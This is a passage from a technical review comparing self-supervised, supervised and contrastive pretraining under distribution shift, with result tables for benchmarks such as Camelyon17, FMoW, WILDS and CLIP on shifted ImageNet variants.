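- linear head bias: b = (OOD accuracy, retrained head) − (OOD accuracy, ordinary head)
- shift sensitivity: s = (ID accuracy, ordinary head) − (OOD accuracy, retrained head)

On MNIST-CIFAR, the self-supervised models had an average OOD accuracy of 86.1% with the retrained head, and their average b and s were 34.8 and 13.7. Their OOD accuracy with the ordinary head was therefore about 51.3%, and their ID accuracy was about 99.8%.

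The sum b + s is the total drop in accuracy from ID to OOD data with the ordinary head. Shi and colleagues call this drop "effective robustness", although the term usually means something else.

Accuracy with a retrained head measures what the features contain, but achieving it requires labelled examples from the new setting. A hospital that installs a model without labelling any of its own slides gets the accuracy of the ordinary head. The paper reports the retrained-head figures and b, and subtracting b from the retrained-head figures gives the ordinary-head figures.

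### Results with retrained and ordinary heads

The table gives OOD accuracy in per cent, averaged over the methods of each kind. The FMoW rows show accuracy on the worst region.

| Test | Retrained head: auto-encoder | Retrained head: self-supervised | Retrained head: supervised | Ordinary head: auto-encoder | Ordinary head: self-supervised | Ordinary head: supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
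| MNIST-CIFAR, vehicle | 79.9 | 86.1 | 51.5 | 50.6 | 51.3 | 50.7 |
| CdSprites, shape, r = 1 | 52.5 | 82.7 | 44.0 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 33.3 |
| Camelyon17, original | 86.9 | 89.8 | 86.8 | 55.2 | 81.0 | 79.4 |
| Camelyon17, r = 0.5 | 86.3 | 85.7 | 81.5 | 65.6 | 77.8 | 78.1 |
| Camelyon17, r = 1 | 83.1 | 80.9 | 73.4 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 67.5 |
| FMoW, original | 22.8 | 29.6 | 35.6 | 15.5 | 22.3 | 28.7 |
| FMoW, r = 0.5 | 20.5 | 30.0 | 32.3 | 17.5 | 23.3 | 26.3 |
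| FMoW, r = 1 | 18.3 | 26.9 | 25.7 | 14.9 | 19.7 | 20.4 |

The MNIST-CIFAR results support the hypothesis about features. The supervised backbone had learned almost nothing about vehicles that a linear head could use, even when the head was trained on randomly paired images, while the self-supervised backbones had learned a good deal. But with the ordinary head, all three kinds of model performed close to chance. That head was trained on images in which the digit perfectly predicted the label, so it relied on the digit instead of the vehicle features.

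CdSprites gave the same result at r = 1, where every method was at chance with the ordinary head. But when r was 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, heads retrained on either supervised or self-supervised features identified the shapes perfectly. A supervised network seems to drop the harder feature only when the easier one can fully replace it. If some training images break the pattern, their loss stays high until the network learns the shape as well. Correlations in collected data are rarely perfect, so the large gaps in these two tests probably overstate what happens in practice.

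The gaps on real images were smaller. On the original Camelyon17, self-supervised features led by 3.0 points with the retrained head and 1.6 points with the ordinary one, though results varied by one to three points between training runs. On FMoW, supervised training scored about 6 points higher with either head. Auto-encoders did poorly on FMoW, which Shi and colleagues attribute to reconstruction's emphasis on fine visual detail. On Camelyon17, auto-encoder features matched the supervised ones with a retrained head but scored only 55.2% with the ordinary head, barely above guessing.

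The clearest advantage for self-supervised training without shifted labels was on Camelyon17 at r = 1, where hospital and diagnosis coincide completely. With the ordinary head, self-supervised models scored 76.8% and the supervised model 67.5%. The evidence is weak, because the supervised result varied by about 6 points between runs and its head bias by about 8. The three self-supervised methods also differed a lot with the retrained head, from 74.8% for BYOL to 85.8% for SimCLR. On FMoW at r = 1, self-supervised training was 1.2 points ahead with the retrained head and 0.7 points behind with the ordinary one. For the retrained head at r = 1, the paper's text gives gaps of 10 points on Camelyon17 and 2 on FMoW, but its tables give 7.5 and 1.2.

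### Low shift sensitivity can mean low accuracy

Shi and colleagues emphasise that supervised models lose more accuracy under distribution shift. On the original FMoW, the supervised model's shift sensitivity was 37.7 points, compared with 9.1 for self-supervised models and 5.0 for auto-encoders. They argue that when the drop is small, in-distribution accuracy better predicts how a model will perform in use.

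Adding s back to the OOD accuracy gives an ID accuracy on FMoW of about 73.3% for the supervised model and about 38.7% for the self-supervised models. The supervised model's accuracy fell much more on the shifted images, but was still 6 points higher than that of the self-supervised models. A fair test of robustness, which the paper does not include, would compare the self-supervised models with supervised ones that also score about 39% ID, such as smaller networks or ones trained for less time.

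Shift sensitivity can be misleading because it can improve while accuracy gets worse, as happened on the adjustable versions of FMoW. As r rose from 0.5 to 1, the supervised model's OOD accuracy fell from 32.3% to 25.7%. Its shift sensitivity also fell, from 25.1 to 12.3 points, because ID accuracy dropped even further, from about 57% to 38%. The researchers attribute the drop in ID accuracy to the way they selected the images.

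### Features that self-supervised training loses or keeps

Self-supervised objectives can also reward shortcuts. According to *Discriminative Axis, Not Data Volume* (2026), a 2021 experiment by Ting Chen and others built images with competing features and found that a few bits of an easy feature could suppress a harder one, or prevent the network from learning it at all. Another 2021 study, by Joshua Robinson and colleagues, traced this tendency to the contrastive loss itself. Shi and colleagues point out that Robinson's group did not retrain the head on shifted data, and suggest that this explains why the two groups reached opposite conclusions. This is plausible, since retraining the head substantially changed their own results. But even with a retrained head, SimSiam reached only 69.2% on the CdSprites shapes, compared with 91.1% for BYOL, so some self-supervised methods do lose part of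 the harder feature. *Fisher Contrastive Learning to Mitigate Feature Suppression* (2026) addresses the problem in a case study of leukaemia diagnosis.

The opposite problem is that self-supervised networks keep unwanted features. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* (2024) trained a network to fill in missing parts of unlabeled images, then trained a linear head on its frozen features to tell which of three web image collections a picture came from. The head was right 78.4% of the time, compared with 82.9% for a fully supervised network and about 33% for guessing. Such features could also reveal which hospital or camera an image came from, and a head trained on biased labels can use them. *On the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Self-Supervised Learning* (2025) lists several attempts to prevent this, including one that gives less weight to training images likely to contain a spurious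 correlation.

The random alterations strongly influence which features a self-supervised network keeps, because the objective trains it to ignore whatever they change. Strong alterations can therefore help break a reliance on texture, as *Disentangling Content from Style to Overcome Shortcut Learning* (2025) notes. They can also remove the shortcut that an experiment is meant to test. Shi and colleagues turned off colour changes for CdSprites because colour was one of the features they wanted to measure. For MNIST-CIFAR, they altered the digit and the photo separately before joining them, so each copy contained both halves, whereas a random crop of the joined image could have cut one away.

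### Corrupted images at test time and during pretraining

Zhong and colleagues (2022), in *Is Self-Supervised Learning More Robust Than Supervised Learning?*, compared the effects of corrupting images at two stages. In the first set of tests, they pretrained networks on clean images and then gave them corrupted ones. In the second, they corrupted the pretraining images, either by changing the brightness of every pixel or by cutting each image into patches and shuffling the patches, or the pixels within them, in one fixed order for the whole dataset. They measured the relative drop in accuracy, so a fall from 80% to 60% counts as 25%.

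Self-supervised networks did better when only the later images were corrupted. Averaged over five image datasets, two supervised ResNet-50 networks lost 39.8% and 40.7% of their accuracy, while nine self-supervised networks lost between 32.8% and 36.5%. However, these were downloaded models that had not been trained with matching alterations or for the same length of time, so the differences, unlike those Shi and colleagues found, cannot be attributed to the objective alone.

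Supervised training was more robust when the pretraining images were corrupted. On CIFAR-10, the supervised network lost 16.7% on average, while the four self-supervised methods lost between 20.3% and 25.2%. The gap was wider on a 100-category subset of ImageNet, where MoCo v2, a contrastive method, lost 28.0%. The paper's text gives the supervised network's drop as 6.65%, but the eight individual results in the paper average about 11%.

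Zhong and colleagues suspected that random cropping was responsible. Contrastive learning depends on two crops of an image being recognisably the same thing, but crops of a shuffled image are jumbles of patches with no common structure. They tested this by cropping first and shuffling afterwards. With patches of 8 by 8 pixels, MoCo v2's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from 59.5% to 73.5%, compared with 82.6% on intact images. Its relative loss of accuracy was then about the same as that of a supervised network trained with the same cropping and shuffling order.

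Van Assel, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *Joint-Embedding vs Reconstruction*, explained this dependence on alterations mathematically for linear networks. If a network learns by matching altered copies, each direction of variation in the data gets a score:

score = v / (v + a).

Here v is how much images differ from one another along that direction, and a is how much the random alterations change an image along it. The network keeps the highest-scoring directions, up to the number of features it can represent.

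Suppose the shape of an object has v = 1 and a = 0.5, which gives a score of 0.67. The thickness of fog in the photos has v = 4, and the alterations hardly affect it, so a = 0.1 and the score is 0.98. A network with room for one feature keeps the fog. If the developer adds random fog of the same strength to the alterations, a becomes 4.1, the score falls to 0.49, and the network keeps the shape. Collecting more photos does not change the ranking, because v and a stay the same. A supervised network can learn to ignore the fog given enough photos, because the fog is unrelated to the labels.

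Tests on CIFAR-10 by Van Assel and colleagues agreed with this. They applied the same type of corruption to the training and test images, and trained SimCLR and a supervised network with identical augmentations. As corruptions such as fog and frost became stronger, the supervised network's accuracy stayed fairly stable, while SimCLR's could fall from about 80% to 40%. Adding some fog to the augmentations raised SimCLR's accuracy on fairly heavy fog from 49.0% to 67.1%. Across 16 corruptions at five strengths, adding the matching corruption helped SimCLR in 67.5% of cases. However, the developer has to know which variation is irrelevant, and that may not be obvious in advance in a new hospital or region.

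### Uneven training data

Large unlabelled collections usually contain many more pictures of some things than of others. Liu, HaoChen and colleagues (2021), in *Self-supervised Learning is More Robust to Dataset Imbalance*, tested how much this harms pretraining. They made pairs of ImageNet subsets with the same total number of images. In one subset of each pair, all categories were equally common, while in the other the largest category had about 250 times as many images as the smallest. They pretrained networks on both, then measured the quality of the features by training a linear probe on the full, balanced ImageNet.

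With 29,000 pretraining images, imbalance reduced MoCo v2's accuracy from 37.0% to 36.6% and the supervised network's from 40.5% to 37.3%. With 116,000 images, the losses were 0.9 and 1.4 points. The supervised features remained more accurate at both sizes, but the self-supervised features were better after fine-tuning to identify birds, cars, pets and aircraft. On these tasks, after pretraining on 29,000 balanced images, MoCo v2 averaged 77.4% and the supervised network 67.4%. Imbalance changed these averages by less than 2 points, so the choice of objective mattered much more than the balance of the data.

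Zhong and colleagues found a similar pattern. Imbalance lowered accuracy by 1.5 points for supervised pretraining and only 0.2 for MoCo v2, but the supervised features were still about 13 points more accurate.

Liu and colleagues also explain the difference by the role of labels, arguing that supervised models learn what separates the common categories, which may not help with the rare ones. They tested this with a modified CIFAR-10. Five common categories had 5,000 images each, with the labelled object in the left half and a random picture in the right half. Five rare categories had ten images each, with a blank left half and the labelled object on the right. The right half was therefore irrelevant to the common categories but essential for the rare ones.

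The researchers then froze the backbones and trained new heads on 25,000 labelled images of the rare categories. The heads reached 70.1% on SimCLR features and 44.3% on supervised features. A backbone trained only on the 50 rare images gave 36.5%, about the same as an untrained one. As in MNIST-CIFAR, the large gap appears once the head is trained on plenty of labels from the data that pretraining lacked.

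They also proved a version of this for a simple linear model with d dimensions. One direction separates two common categories, and a second identifies a rare one. The second direction also varies strongly within the common categories, where it is unrelated to the label. The supervised network learns the first direction but very little of the second. Because there are only a few rare examples, it can separate them more easily by memorising their random noise, which is larger than the useful signal in each example when d is large. The self-supervised network keeps the directions that vary most, so it learns the second one from the common examples.

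The proof relies on the useful direction having large variation. When the irrelevant direction varies most, as in the fog example, the same preference keeps the wrong feature. Whether the unlabelled objective helps therefore depends on the data and the alterations.

*Comparative analysis of supervised and self-supervised learning* (Espis, Marzi and Diciotti, 2025) challenges the idea that self-supervised training generally copes better with class imbalance. It compares the two kinds of training on brain scans, chest X-rays and retinal scans. Three of the four tasks had only about 800 to 1,200 training images, and the fourth had about 33,500. Both kinds of training used the same datasets and image alterations. When the researchers withheld some of the labels, the self-supervised networks still pretrained on all the images, while the supervised networks trained only on the labelled ones. The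 supervised loss gave more weight to the rarer class. The researchers varied the class balance from 10:90 to 90:10 and repeated the experiments 30 times on the small datasets and five times on the large one.

Supervised training was usually more accurate, and in most settings it was also more robust to imbalance. Self-supervised training was clearly better only on the large dataset with 1% of the labels, where it had pretrained on about 100 times as many images as the supervised network. Espis and colleagues did not systematically tune the settings of either method, and larger batches might have helped self-supervised training. They expect that pretraining on a large outside collection could reduce or reverse the gap. That would again give the self-supervised model more data than the supervised one, so the comparison would not isolate the effect of the training objective.

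## Adding unlabelled data from the shifted setting

A hospital that wants to use a tumour detector may have no labelled slides of its own, but it usually has an archive of unlabelled ones. Unsupervised domain adaptation trains a model on labelled examples from one setting, the source, and unlabelled examples from the setting where people will use it, the target. Shi and colleagues tested self-supervised models trained without unlabelled images from the new hospital. With an ordinary head, these models beat supervised training on Camelyon17 by only 1.6 points. Adding unlabelled images from that hospital can make the gain several times larger, but similar data has helped little or not at all on most of the other WILDS datasets.

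### WILDS with unlabelled data

*Extending the WILDS Benchmark for Unsupervised Adaptation* (Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, 2021) added 14.5 million unlabelled examples to eight of the ten WILDS datasets and left the labelled data and test sets unchanged. Camelyon17 gained about 600,000 tissue patches from the test hospital, and FMoW about 173,000 satellite images from the test years. iWildCam has no spare images from the test cameras, so the researchers used 819,000 photos from 3,215 other cameras.

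Three of the remaining datasets also involve new places or new kinds of object. In PovertyMap, models predict the wealth of an area from satellite images of unfamiliar countries. In GlobalWheat, they locate wheat heads in photos of unfamiliar fields, and in OGB-MolPCBA, they predict the biological activity of molecules with unfamiliar core structures. The last two datasets contain text. CivilComments is the toxic-comment task, and in Amazon, models predict the star ratings of reviews by new users.

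Sagawa and colleagues compared three families of methods:

- **Domain-invariant training** pushes the network towards features that look the same in both settings. CORAL penalises differences in the averages and correlations of the features. DANN trains a second classifier to tell source from target, and trains the backbone to make that classifier fail.
- **Self-training** uses pseudo-labels, the guessed labels that Carmon and colleagues used against adversarial attacks. Pseudo-Label and FixMatch update their guesses in every batch. FixMatch guesses from a lightly altered image and then trains on a heavily altered copy. Noisy Student finishes training one model, labels all the data with it, trains a new model on the result, and repeats.
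- **Self-supervised pretraining** comes before fine-tuning on the source labels. For images the researchers used SwAV, a contrastive method that sorts images into clusters and trains the network to put two views of one image in the same cluster. For text they used masked-word prediction.

The baseline was supervised training on the source labels alone. On the image classification tasks and PovertyMap, it included strong random alterations to the images, such as rotations, colour changes and blanked-out patches. The researchers tried ten random hyperparameter settings for each method on each dataset and chose the best using labelled data from another shifted setting. For the pretrained models, they tuned only the fine-tuning stage and ran the pretraining with default hyperparameters.

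The table gives OOD scores, where higher is better. A dash marks a combination that the researchers did not run.

| Dataset (score) | Baseline | CORAL | DANN | Pseudo-Label | FixMatch | Noisy Student | Self-supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam (macro F1) | 32.2 | 27.9 | 31.9 | 30.3 | 31.0 | 32.1 | 29.0 |
| Camelyon17 (accuracy) | 82.0 | 77.9 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 71.0 | 86.7 | 91.4 |
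| FMoW (worst-region accuracy) | 34.8 | 34.1 | 34.6 | 33.7 | 32.1 | 37.8 | 36.3 |
| PovertyMap (correlation) | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.33 | – | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.45 |
| GlobalWheat (average accuracy) | 50.5 | – | – | 42.7 | – | 49.3 | – |
| OGB-MolPCBA (average precision) | 28.3 | 26.6 | 20.4 | 19.7 | – | 27.5 | – |
| CivilComments (worst-group accuracy) | 66.6 | – | – | 66.9 | – | – | 65.7 |
| Amazon (accuracy for 10th-percentile user) | 54.2 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 52.3 | – | – | 53.9 |

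Only Camelyon17 and FMoW show clear gains. On Camelyon17, SwAV raised accuracy by 9.4 points and reduced the variation between runs from the baseline's roughly 7 points to 2. On FMoW, Noisy Student gained 3.0 points. SwAV gained 1.5, about as much as the baseline varied between runs. Domain-invariant training did not beat the baseline on any dataset.

The unlabelled images do contain useful information. Training on the true labels, which were available for some of these images, raised the score to 58.7% on FMoW and 44.0 on iWildCam. The methods achieved only a small part of that improvement. On the two text datasets, even true labels added less than 3 points, so unlabelled text could add little there.

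Faulty code probably doesn't explain the poor results. Sagawa and colleagues ran the same methods on DomainNet, a standard test with photos as the source and sketches as the target. FixMatch raised accuracy from 35.9% to 50.2%, and every other method except CORAL also helped. Yet FixMatch scored below the baseline on all four WILDS datasets where they tried it.

### How a classifier can carry over between separate domains

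Domain-invariant training is based on the idea that a classifier will transfer if source and target data look alike to it. Shen, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Connect, Not Collapse*, showed that contrastive pretraining can transfer even when the two look different. In their example, pretraining uses sketches and photos of clocks and butterflies, but only the sketches have labels.

Pretraining alters each image at random, so an altered copy can resemble an image from another group. A small crop may leave a fragment that could come from a clock or a butterfly, and removing the colour can make a photo look like a sketch. The second column below shows one possible set of probabilities that a single copy resembles each group. The third shows the probabilities for one copy when another copy of the same image resembles a clock sketch.

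| Group | One altered copy of a clock sketch | Partner of a copy that resembles a clock sketch |
|---|---|---|
| Clock sketch (same class and domain) | 0.60 | ρ = 0.425 |
| Clock photo (same class, other domain) | 0.20 | α = 0.255 |
| Butterfly sketch (other class, same domain) | 0.15 | β = 0.200 |
| Butterfly photo (both different) | 0.05 | γ = 0.120 |

For example, α is 2 × (0.60 × 0.20 + 0.15 × 0.05). The first product covers originals that are clocks, the second covers butterflies, and the factor of 2 accounts for both sketches and photos.

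Contrastive training gives matched copies similar features. For the version of the loss that Shen and colleagues analysed, the learned features are patterns that assign +1 to some groups and −1 to others. The strength of a pattern is the probability that two matched copies agree on it minus the probability that they disagree.

| Pattern | Clock sketch | Butterfly sketch | Clock photo | Butterfly photo | Strength |
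|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 | ρ + α − β − γ = 0.36 |
| Domain | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | ρ + β − α − γ = 0.25 |
| Mixed | +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 | ρ + γ − α − β = 0.09 |

A fourth pattern is always the strongest, but it is the same for every image and so carries no information. A network with room for three features keeps this constant pattern, the class pattern and the domain pattern. A head trained on the labelled sketches can only use the class pattern to tell the classes apart, because the domain pattern is +1 for sketches of both classes. It therefore classifies every photo correctly, even though the domain pattern keeps photos and sketches far apart.

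The danger is the mixed pattern, which also separates clock sketches from butterfly sketches perfectly but gives the wrong answer for every photo. It is weaker than the class pattern if α > γ, and weaker than the domain pattern if β > γ. Shen and colleagues therefore require that random alterations change both class and domain less often than they change either one alone, and that they most often change neither:

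ρ > max(α, β) and min(α, β) > γ.

They proved that a similar result holds for many classes, under a simplified model of which images can resemble each other. The error on the target shrinks as the number of images grows, and shrinks faster when α and β exceed γ by a wide margin. Later work by Jeff HaoChen and colleagues requires only α > γ. The example shows why this can be enough. If α stays above γ but β falls below it, the network keeps the class and mixed patterns. These patterns agree on sketches and conflict on photos, and a head with small weights follows the stronger one, the class pattern.

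DANN has no safeguard against matching the wrong classes across domains. It can make sketches and photos indistinguishable by pairing each class of sketch with a different class of photo, such as clocks with butterflies. This would satisfy its objective but misclassify every photo.

### Tests of the explanation

Shen and colleagues pretrained models with SwAV on unlabelled images from the source and target domains, then fine-tuned them on the source labels. Averaged over 12 pairs of domains in DomainNet, accuracy on the target was 44.9%, compared with 37.7% for supervised training with the same image augmentations and 45.8% for DANN. On Living-17, where source and target contain different subtypes of the same 17 animal categories, SwAV reached 75.1% and supervised training 63.3%. Adding unlabelled images from other domains raised SwAV's accuracy to 51.7% on DomainNet and 82.0% on Living-17.

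As the theory predicts, the domains remained distinguishable in the learned features. A classifier using SwAV features could tell which of two DomainNet domains an image came from with 8% error, compared with 14% for DANN features. The directions that separated domains were almost perpendicular to those that separated classes.

Shen and colleagues also estimated α, β and γ on real images. They trained a classifier to tell altered images of two groups apart and used its error rate to measure how often the groups overlap. The condition held for both datasets. Across the 12 DomainNet pairs, the ratios α/γ and β/γ explained 78% of the variation in target accuracy, measured as the gain over the worst source for the same target. This evidence is only suggestive, because the fit has two parameters and 12 points. In a more direct test, they pretrained only on the images whose domain was easiest for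 a classifier to identify, which do least to connect the domains. Target accuracy was 4 to 16 points lower than with random subsets of the same size.

A recent theoretical result reaches a compatible conclusion by another route. Alvandi and Rezaei (2025), in *Revisiting Theory of Contrastive Learning for Domain Generalization*, bound the classification loss after a shift by the contrastive loss from pretraining, an allowance for limited data and a penalty for the shift. The penalty depends on δ, the change in a class's average feature vector between pretraining and use, and grows at most in proportion to its size. For two classes i and j it contains the term

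f(x) · (δ_i − δ_j),

where f(x) is the feature vector of an input x. If clocks and butterflies both move by the same amount in the same direction, δ_i − δ_j is zero and so is the penalty. This is what the domain pattern does in the four-group example, whereas the mixed pattern moves the two classes in opposite directions. The bound is of limited practical use, because a developer without labels from the new setting cannot calculate its class averages.

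### Self-training after contrastive pretraining

Self-training and contrastive pretraining, the two families of methods that helped on WILDS, can also work together. *Complementary Benefits of Contrastive Learning and Self-Training Under Distribution Shift* (Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2023) combines them by pretraining with SwAV on unlabelled source and target images, fine-tuning on the source labels, and then running FixMatch on the same target images. The paper covers eight shifts, including Living-17, FMoW and a shift from computer renderings to real photos. All networks started from random weights. The table gives average OOD accuracy in per cent.

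| Training | Eight shifts | FMoW |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised, source labels only | 48.9 | 56.5 |
| Self-training | 57.0 | 56.8 |
| Contrastive pretraining | 62.4 | 61.8 |
| Both | 67.6 | 65.3 |

When there was no shift and the networks had 10% of the labels plus unlabelled images from the same source, adding self-training to contrastive pretraining raised accuracy only from 79.3% to 80.1%. The target images also had to be included in both stages. Pretraining on source images alone and then self-training on the target gave about the same result as contrastive pretraining on both domains without self-training.

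Garg and colleagues compared source-trained and target-trained linear heads, much as Shi and colleagues did, to see what each stage contributed. Contrastive pretraining raised the target-trained head's accuracy by about 14 points, so it improved the features. Self-training hardly changed that accuracy but brought the source-trained head's accuracy closer to it. It therefore reduced the source-trained head's reliance on features that work only in the source, without needing target labels.

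A simplified model explains why the order matters. Each input has one useful feature, which separates the two classes by a margin m in both domains. It also has k spurious measurements, which equal the label exactly in the source but are random noise with spread s in the target. A linear classifier trained on the source gives weight m to the useful feature and a total weight of √k to the spurious ones. On the target, the useful feature contributes m² to the score and the noise has a spread of √k · s, so accuracy is

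Φ( m² / (√k · s) ),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve. With m = 0.5, k = 20 and s = 1, that is about 52%. The classifier's guessed labels then mostly follow the noise, and training on them strengthens the mistake until accuracy is close to 50%. If m is at least as large as s, the guesses are good enough for self-training to remove the spurious weight, and accuracy approaches 100%. Contrastive pretraining on both domains shrinks the spurious measurements relative to the useful feature. It does not eliminate them, but self-training can then start from mostly correct guesses.

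This fits the results on FMoW, where FixMatch gained 0.3 points alone and 3.5 after contrastive pretraining. It may also help explain why Noisy Student did better on WILDS than FixMatch, which trains on its own predictions from the start. Sagawa and colleagues suspect that constantly updating these predictions hurts generalisation. Even after contrastive pretraining, self-training can reduce accuracy in deep networks. Garg and colleagues saw losses of more than 10 points when the whole network overfitted to confident wrong labels, and found that strong image augmentation helped prevent this.

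*MAST* (2026) applies a similar combination to wildlife sound recordings from new sites and times. It pretrains by masked prediction, trains on a large set of pseudo-labelled recordings, and then returns to the clean labels to keep errors from accumulating.

### Corrupted images and averaged models

For corruptions, a developer can produce or collect unlabelled examples fairly easily. In *Self-Soupervision*, Fuller, Green and Shelhamer (2026) built on "model soups", which average the weights of several fine-tuned copies of one network. They started with a network pretrained by masked prediction on ImageNet and trained four copies further, without labels, on half of the ImageNet-C test images. They then fine-tuned the copies on ordinary labelled ImageNet photos, averaged their weights and tested the resulting network on the other half. They did the same with LAION-C, a newer set of corruptions.

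Accuracy was 35.7% on ImageNet-C and 29.5% on LAION-C, compared with 32.3% and 22.9% for a similar model soup that used only ordinary ImageNet images. Accuracy on ordinary photos stayed at about 79%.

Most of this gain came from the shifted data, not the new way of mixing models. A simpler soup, in which all the copies shared one unlabelled training run on the corrupted images, reached 35.1% and 27.4%. Averaging still mattered, because the best single copy scored only 31.4% and 23.4%.

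The benefit was also specific to the corruptions in the unlabelled data. Training on ImageNet-C raised accuracy on LAION-C by only 0.4 points, and training on LAION-C raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 0.2. Fuller and colleagues acknowledge that unlabelled shifted data may not be available.

Test-time adaptation, in which the model keeps adjusting to unlabelled inputs while in use, raised the ordinary ImageNet soup from 32.4% to 34.1% on ImageNet-C. Training on corrupted images beforehand raised it more, and using both gave 37.5%.

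### Why the results disagree

The studies differ in their starting points. Sagawa and colleagues started their iWildCam and FMoW models, including the baselines, from ImageNet weights. They started their Camelyon17 models from random weights, and SwAV helped most there. Both Shen and colleagues and Garg and colleagues also compared against networks without pretraining, which leaves more room for improvement. The pattern is the same on DomainNet. SwAV added 2.3 points when Sagawa and colleagues tested it starting from ImageNet weights, and an average of 7.2 points in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, though the two groups used different selections of images.

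Another difference is where the unlabelled images came from. Shen, Garg and Fuller and their colleagues all used images from the target, as did Sagawa and colleagues on Camelyon17 and FMoW. On iWildCam, the unlabelled photos came from other cameras, and about 13% of them had labels that do not occur in the labelled data. But on PovertyMap, unlabelled images from the target countries did not help. That task is unusual, because the model predicts a number from seven-channel images, for which researchers have few tested alterations.

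In *Connect Later*, Qu and Xie (2024) looked for an explanation in the condition that Shen and colleagues proposed, and estimated α, β and γ using the same method.

| Dataset | α | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| iWildCam | 0.116 | 0.071 | 0.076 |
| Camelyon17 | 0.160 | 0.198 | 0.152 |

The condition holds on Camelyon17 but not on iWildCam, where β is smaller than γ. Consistent with this, contrastive pretraining raised the OOD score from 65.2% to 91.4% on Camelyon17 but only from 30.4 to 31.2 on iWildCam.

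The network's starting point and the origin of the unlabelled images explain the failure on iWildCam at least as well as the violation does. The violation is only 0.005, and the dataset still meets the weaker condition α > γ, by a wider margin than Camelyon17 does. The formula that Shen and colleagues fitted to DomainNet gives most weight to α/γ, which is 1.53 on iWildCam and 1.05 on Camelyon17, so it would predict more transfer on iWildCam. The iWildCam network was also pretrained on ImageNet rather than on camera-trap photos, so the experiment did not test a theory about pretraining on source and target.

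The gain from unlabelled data also looks larger when the baseline is weaker. On Camelyon17, supervised training scored 65.2% without image alterations in experiments by Qu and Xie, and 82.0% with strong general alterations in those by Sagawa and colleagues. When Qu and Xie altered the training images specifically to imitate differences in staining, supervised training reached 90.5% with no unlabelled data, 0.9 points below the 91.4% from contrastive pretraining.

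Such targeted alterations also work where pretraining does not. For iWildCam, Qu and Xie cut out the animals and pasted them onto backgrounds from other cameras that had photographed the same species. This raised the score from 30.4 to 36.1, more than any method using unlabelled data achieved in the WILDS comparison.

Pretraining followed by fine-tuning with targeted alterations worked best, scoring 94.9% on Camelyon17 and 36.9 on iWildCam. The gain from combining them was clearest in classifying astronomical objects, where experts can label only near, bright ones but the model must also handle distant, faint ones. Supervised training scored 61.3%, pretraining alone 67.8%, simulating greater distance alone 67.5%, and the combination 79.9%.

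To design targeted alterations, a developer must know how the settings differ and be able to imitate the difference. *D-GAP* (2025) tries to avoid this by using alterations that need no redesign for each dataset. Unlabelled target data is most useful when nobody can describe the shift in advance, but in those cases a developer also cannot easily check whether the usual crops and colour changes connect the two settings.

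## Large-scale pretraining on web images: CLIP and DINOv3

Targeted alterations and unlabelled data from the new setting both require a developer to know where people will use the model. Another approach is to pretrain once on so many varied web images that most later inputs resemble something in the collection. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learned from 400 million captioned images. DINOv3, which Meta released in August 2025, trained without captions, mostly on images selected from a pool of about 17 billion. Both are much more accurate than ordinary ImageNet models on many shifted test sets. Most of the tests below are meant to explain why.

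### How CLIP learns from captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues built CLIP's training set by searching public web sources for images whose accompanying text matched one of 500,000 queries, largely words and phrases from English Wikipedia (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). They kept at most 20,000 images per query so that the most common subjects would not dominate. People wrote the captions, but not as labels for any task, so researchers usually call this kind of training "weakly supervised".

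Radford and colleagues first trained a network to predict each image's caption word by word. Predicting which words the caption contains, in any order, was about three times as efficient. Matching captions to images was about four times as efficient as that, and CLIP uses this task.

CLIP has two networks, an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors of the same length. For a batch of N images and their captions, let s_ij be the cosine similarity between image i and caption j. The loss is the average over i of

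½ · { −ln [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ij / τ) ] − ln [ exp(s_ii / τ) / Σ_j exp(s_ji / τ) ] }.

The first term is small when image i is closer to its own caption than to the other captions, and the second is small when caption i is closer to its own image than to the other images. This is the SimCLR loss with a caption in place of the second altered copy. Each batch holds 32,768 pairs, so each image is compared with 32,767 wrong captions. The temperature τ is learned during training, and the only alteration to the images is a random crop.

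Captions therefore do much of what alterations do in SimCLR. If people caption a foggy photo of a dog and a sunny one in the same way, representing the fog does nothing to reduce the loss. But representing anything that regularly appears alongside a caption can help with the matching.

To use CLIP as a classifier, someone writes a short text for each category, such as "A photo of a dog." The text encoder turns these texts into vectors, which serve as the weights of a linear head. For example, an image might have a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the dog text, 0.25 with a wolf text and 0.20 with a car text. Dividing these by a temperature τ of 0.01, the smallest value that Radford and colleagues allowed, gives 28, 25 and 20, which a softmax converts to probabilities of about 95%, 5% and 0.03%.

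CLIP's accuracy depends on the wording of its text prompts. Putting the category name into a sentence raised ImageNet accuracy by 1.3 percentage points over the bare name, and averaging over 80 different sentences added another 3.5. Bare names can also be ambiguous. For example, ImageNet has separate "crane" categories for the bird and the construction machine.

The best CLIP model matched the original ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet, classifying 76.2% of test photos correctly zero-shot, without using any of the dataset's 1.28 million labelled training images. A linear probe trained on CLIP's features needed 16 labelled images per category to reach the same accuracy. Across all the datasets Radford and colleagues tested, the median was 5.4 images per category, with a range of less than one to 184. Zero-shot CLIP did poorly on satellite images and patches of lymph node tissue.

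### Accuracy on shifted versions of ImageNet

ResNet-101, a 101-layer network trained on ImageNet's labels, has the same ImageNet accuracy as the best CLIP model. On seven natural distribution shifts, ResNet-101 makes five times as many mistakes as it does on ImageNet. Radford and colleagues found that zero-shot CLIP models reduced the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on shifted data by up to 75%.

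The advantage does not depend on high ImageNet accuracy. The table gives accuracy in per cent for a ResNet-101 and for one of OpenAI's smaller CLIP models, ViT-B/32. The figures come from Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*

| Test set | ResNet-101 | CLIP ViT-B/32, zero-shot |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 77.2 | 63.4 |
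| ImageNet-V2 | 65.6 | 56.0 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 27.6 | 42.3 |
| ImageNet-R | 39.8 | 69.2 |
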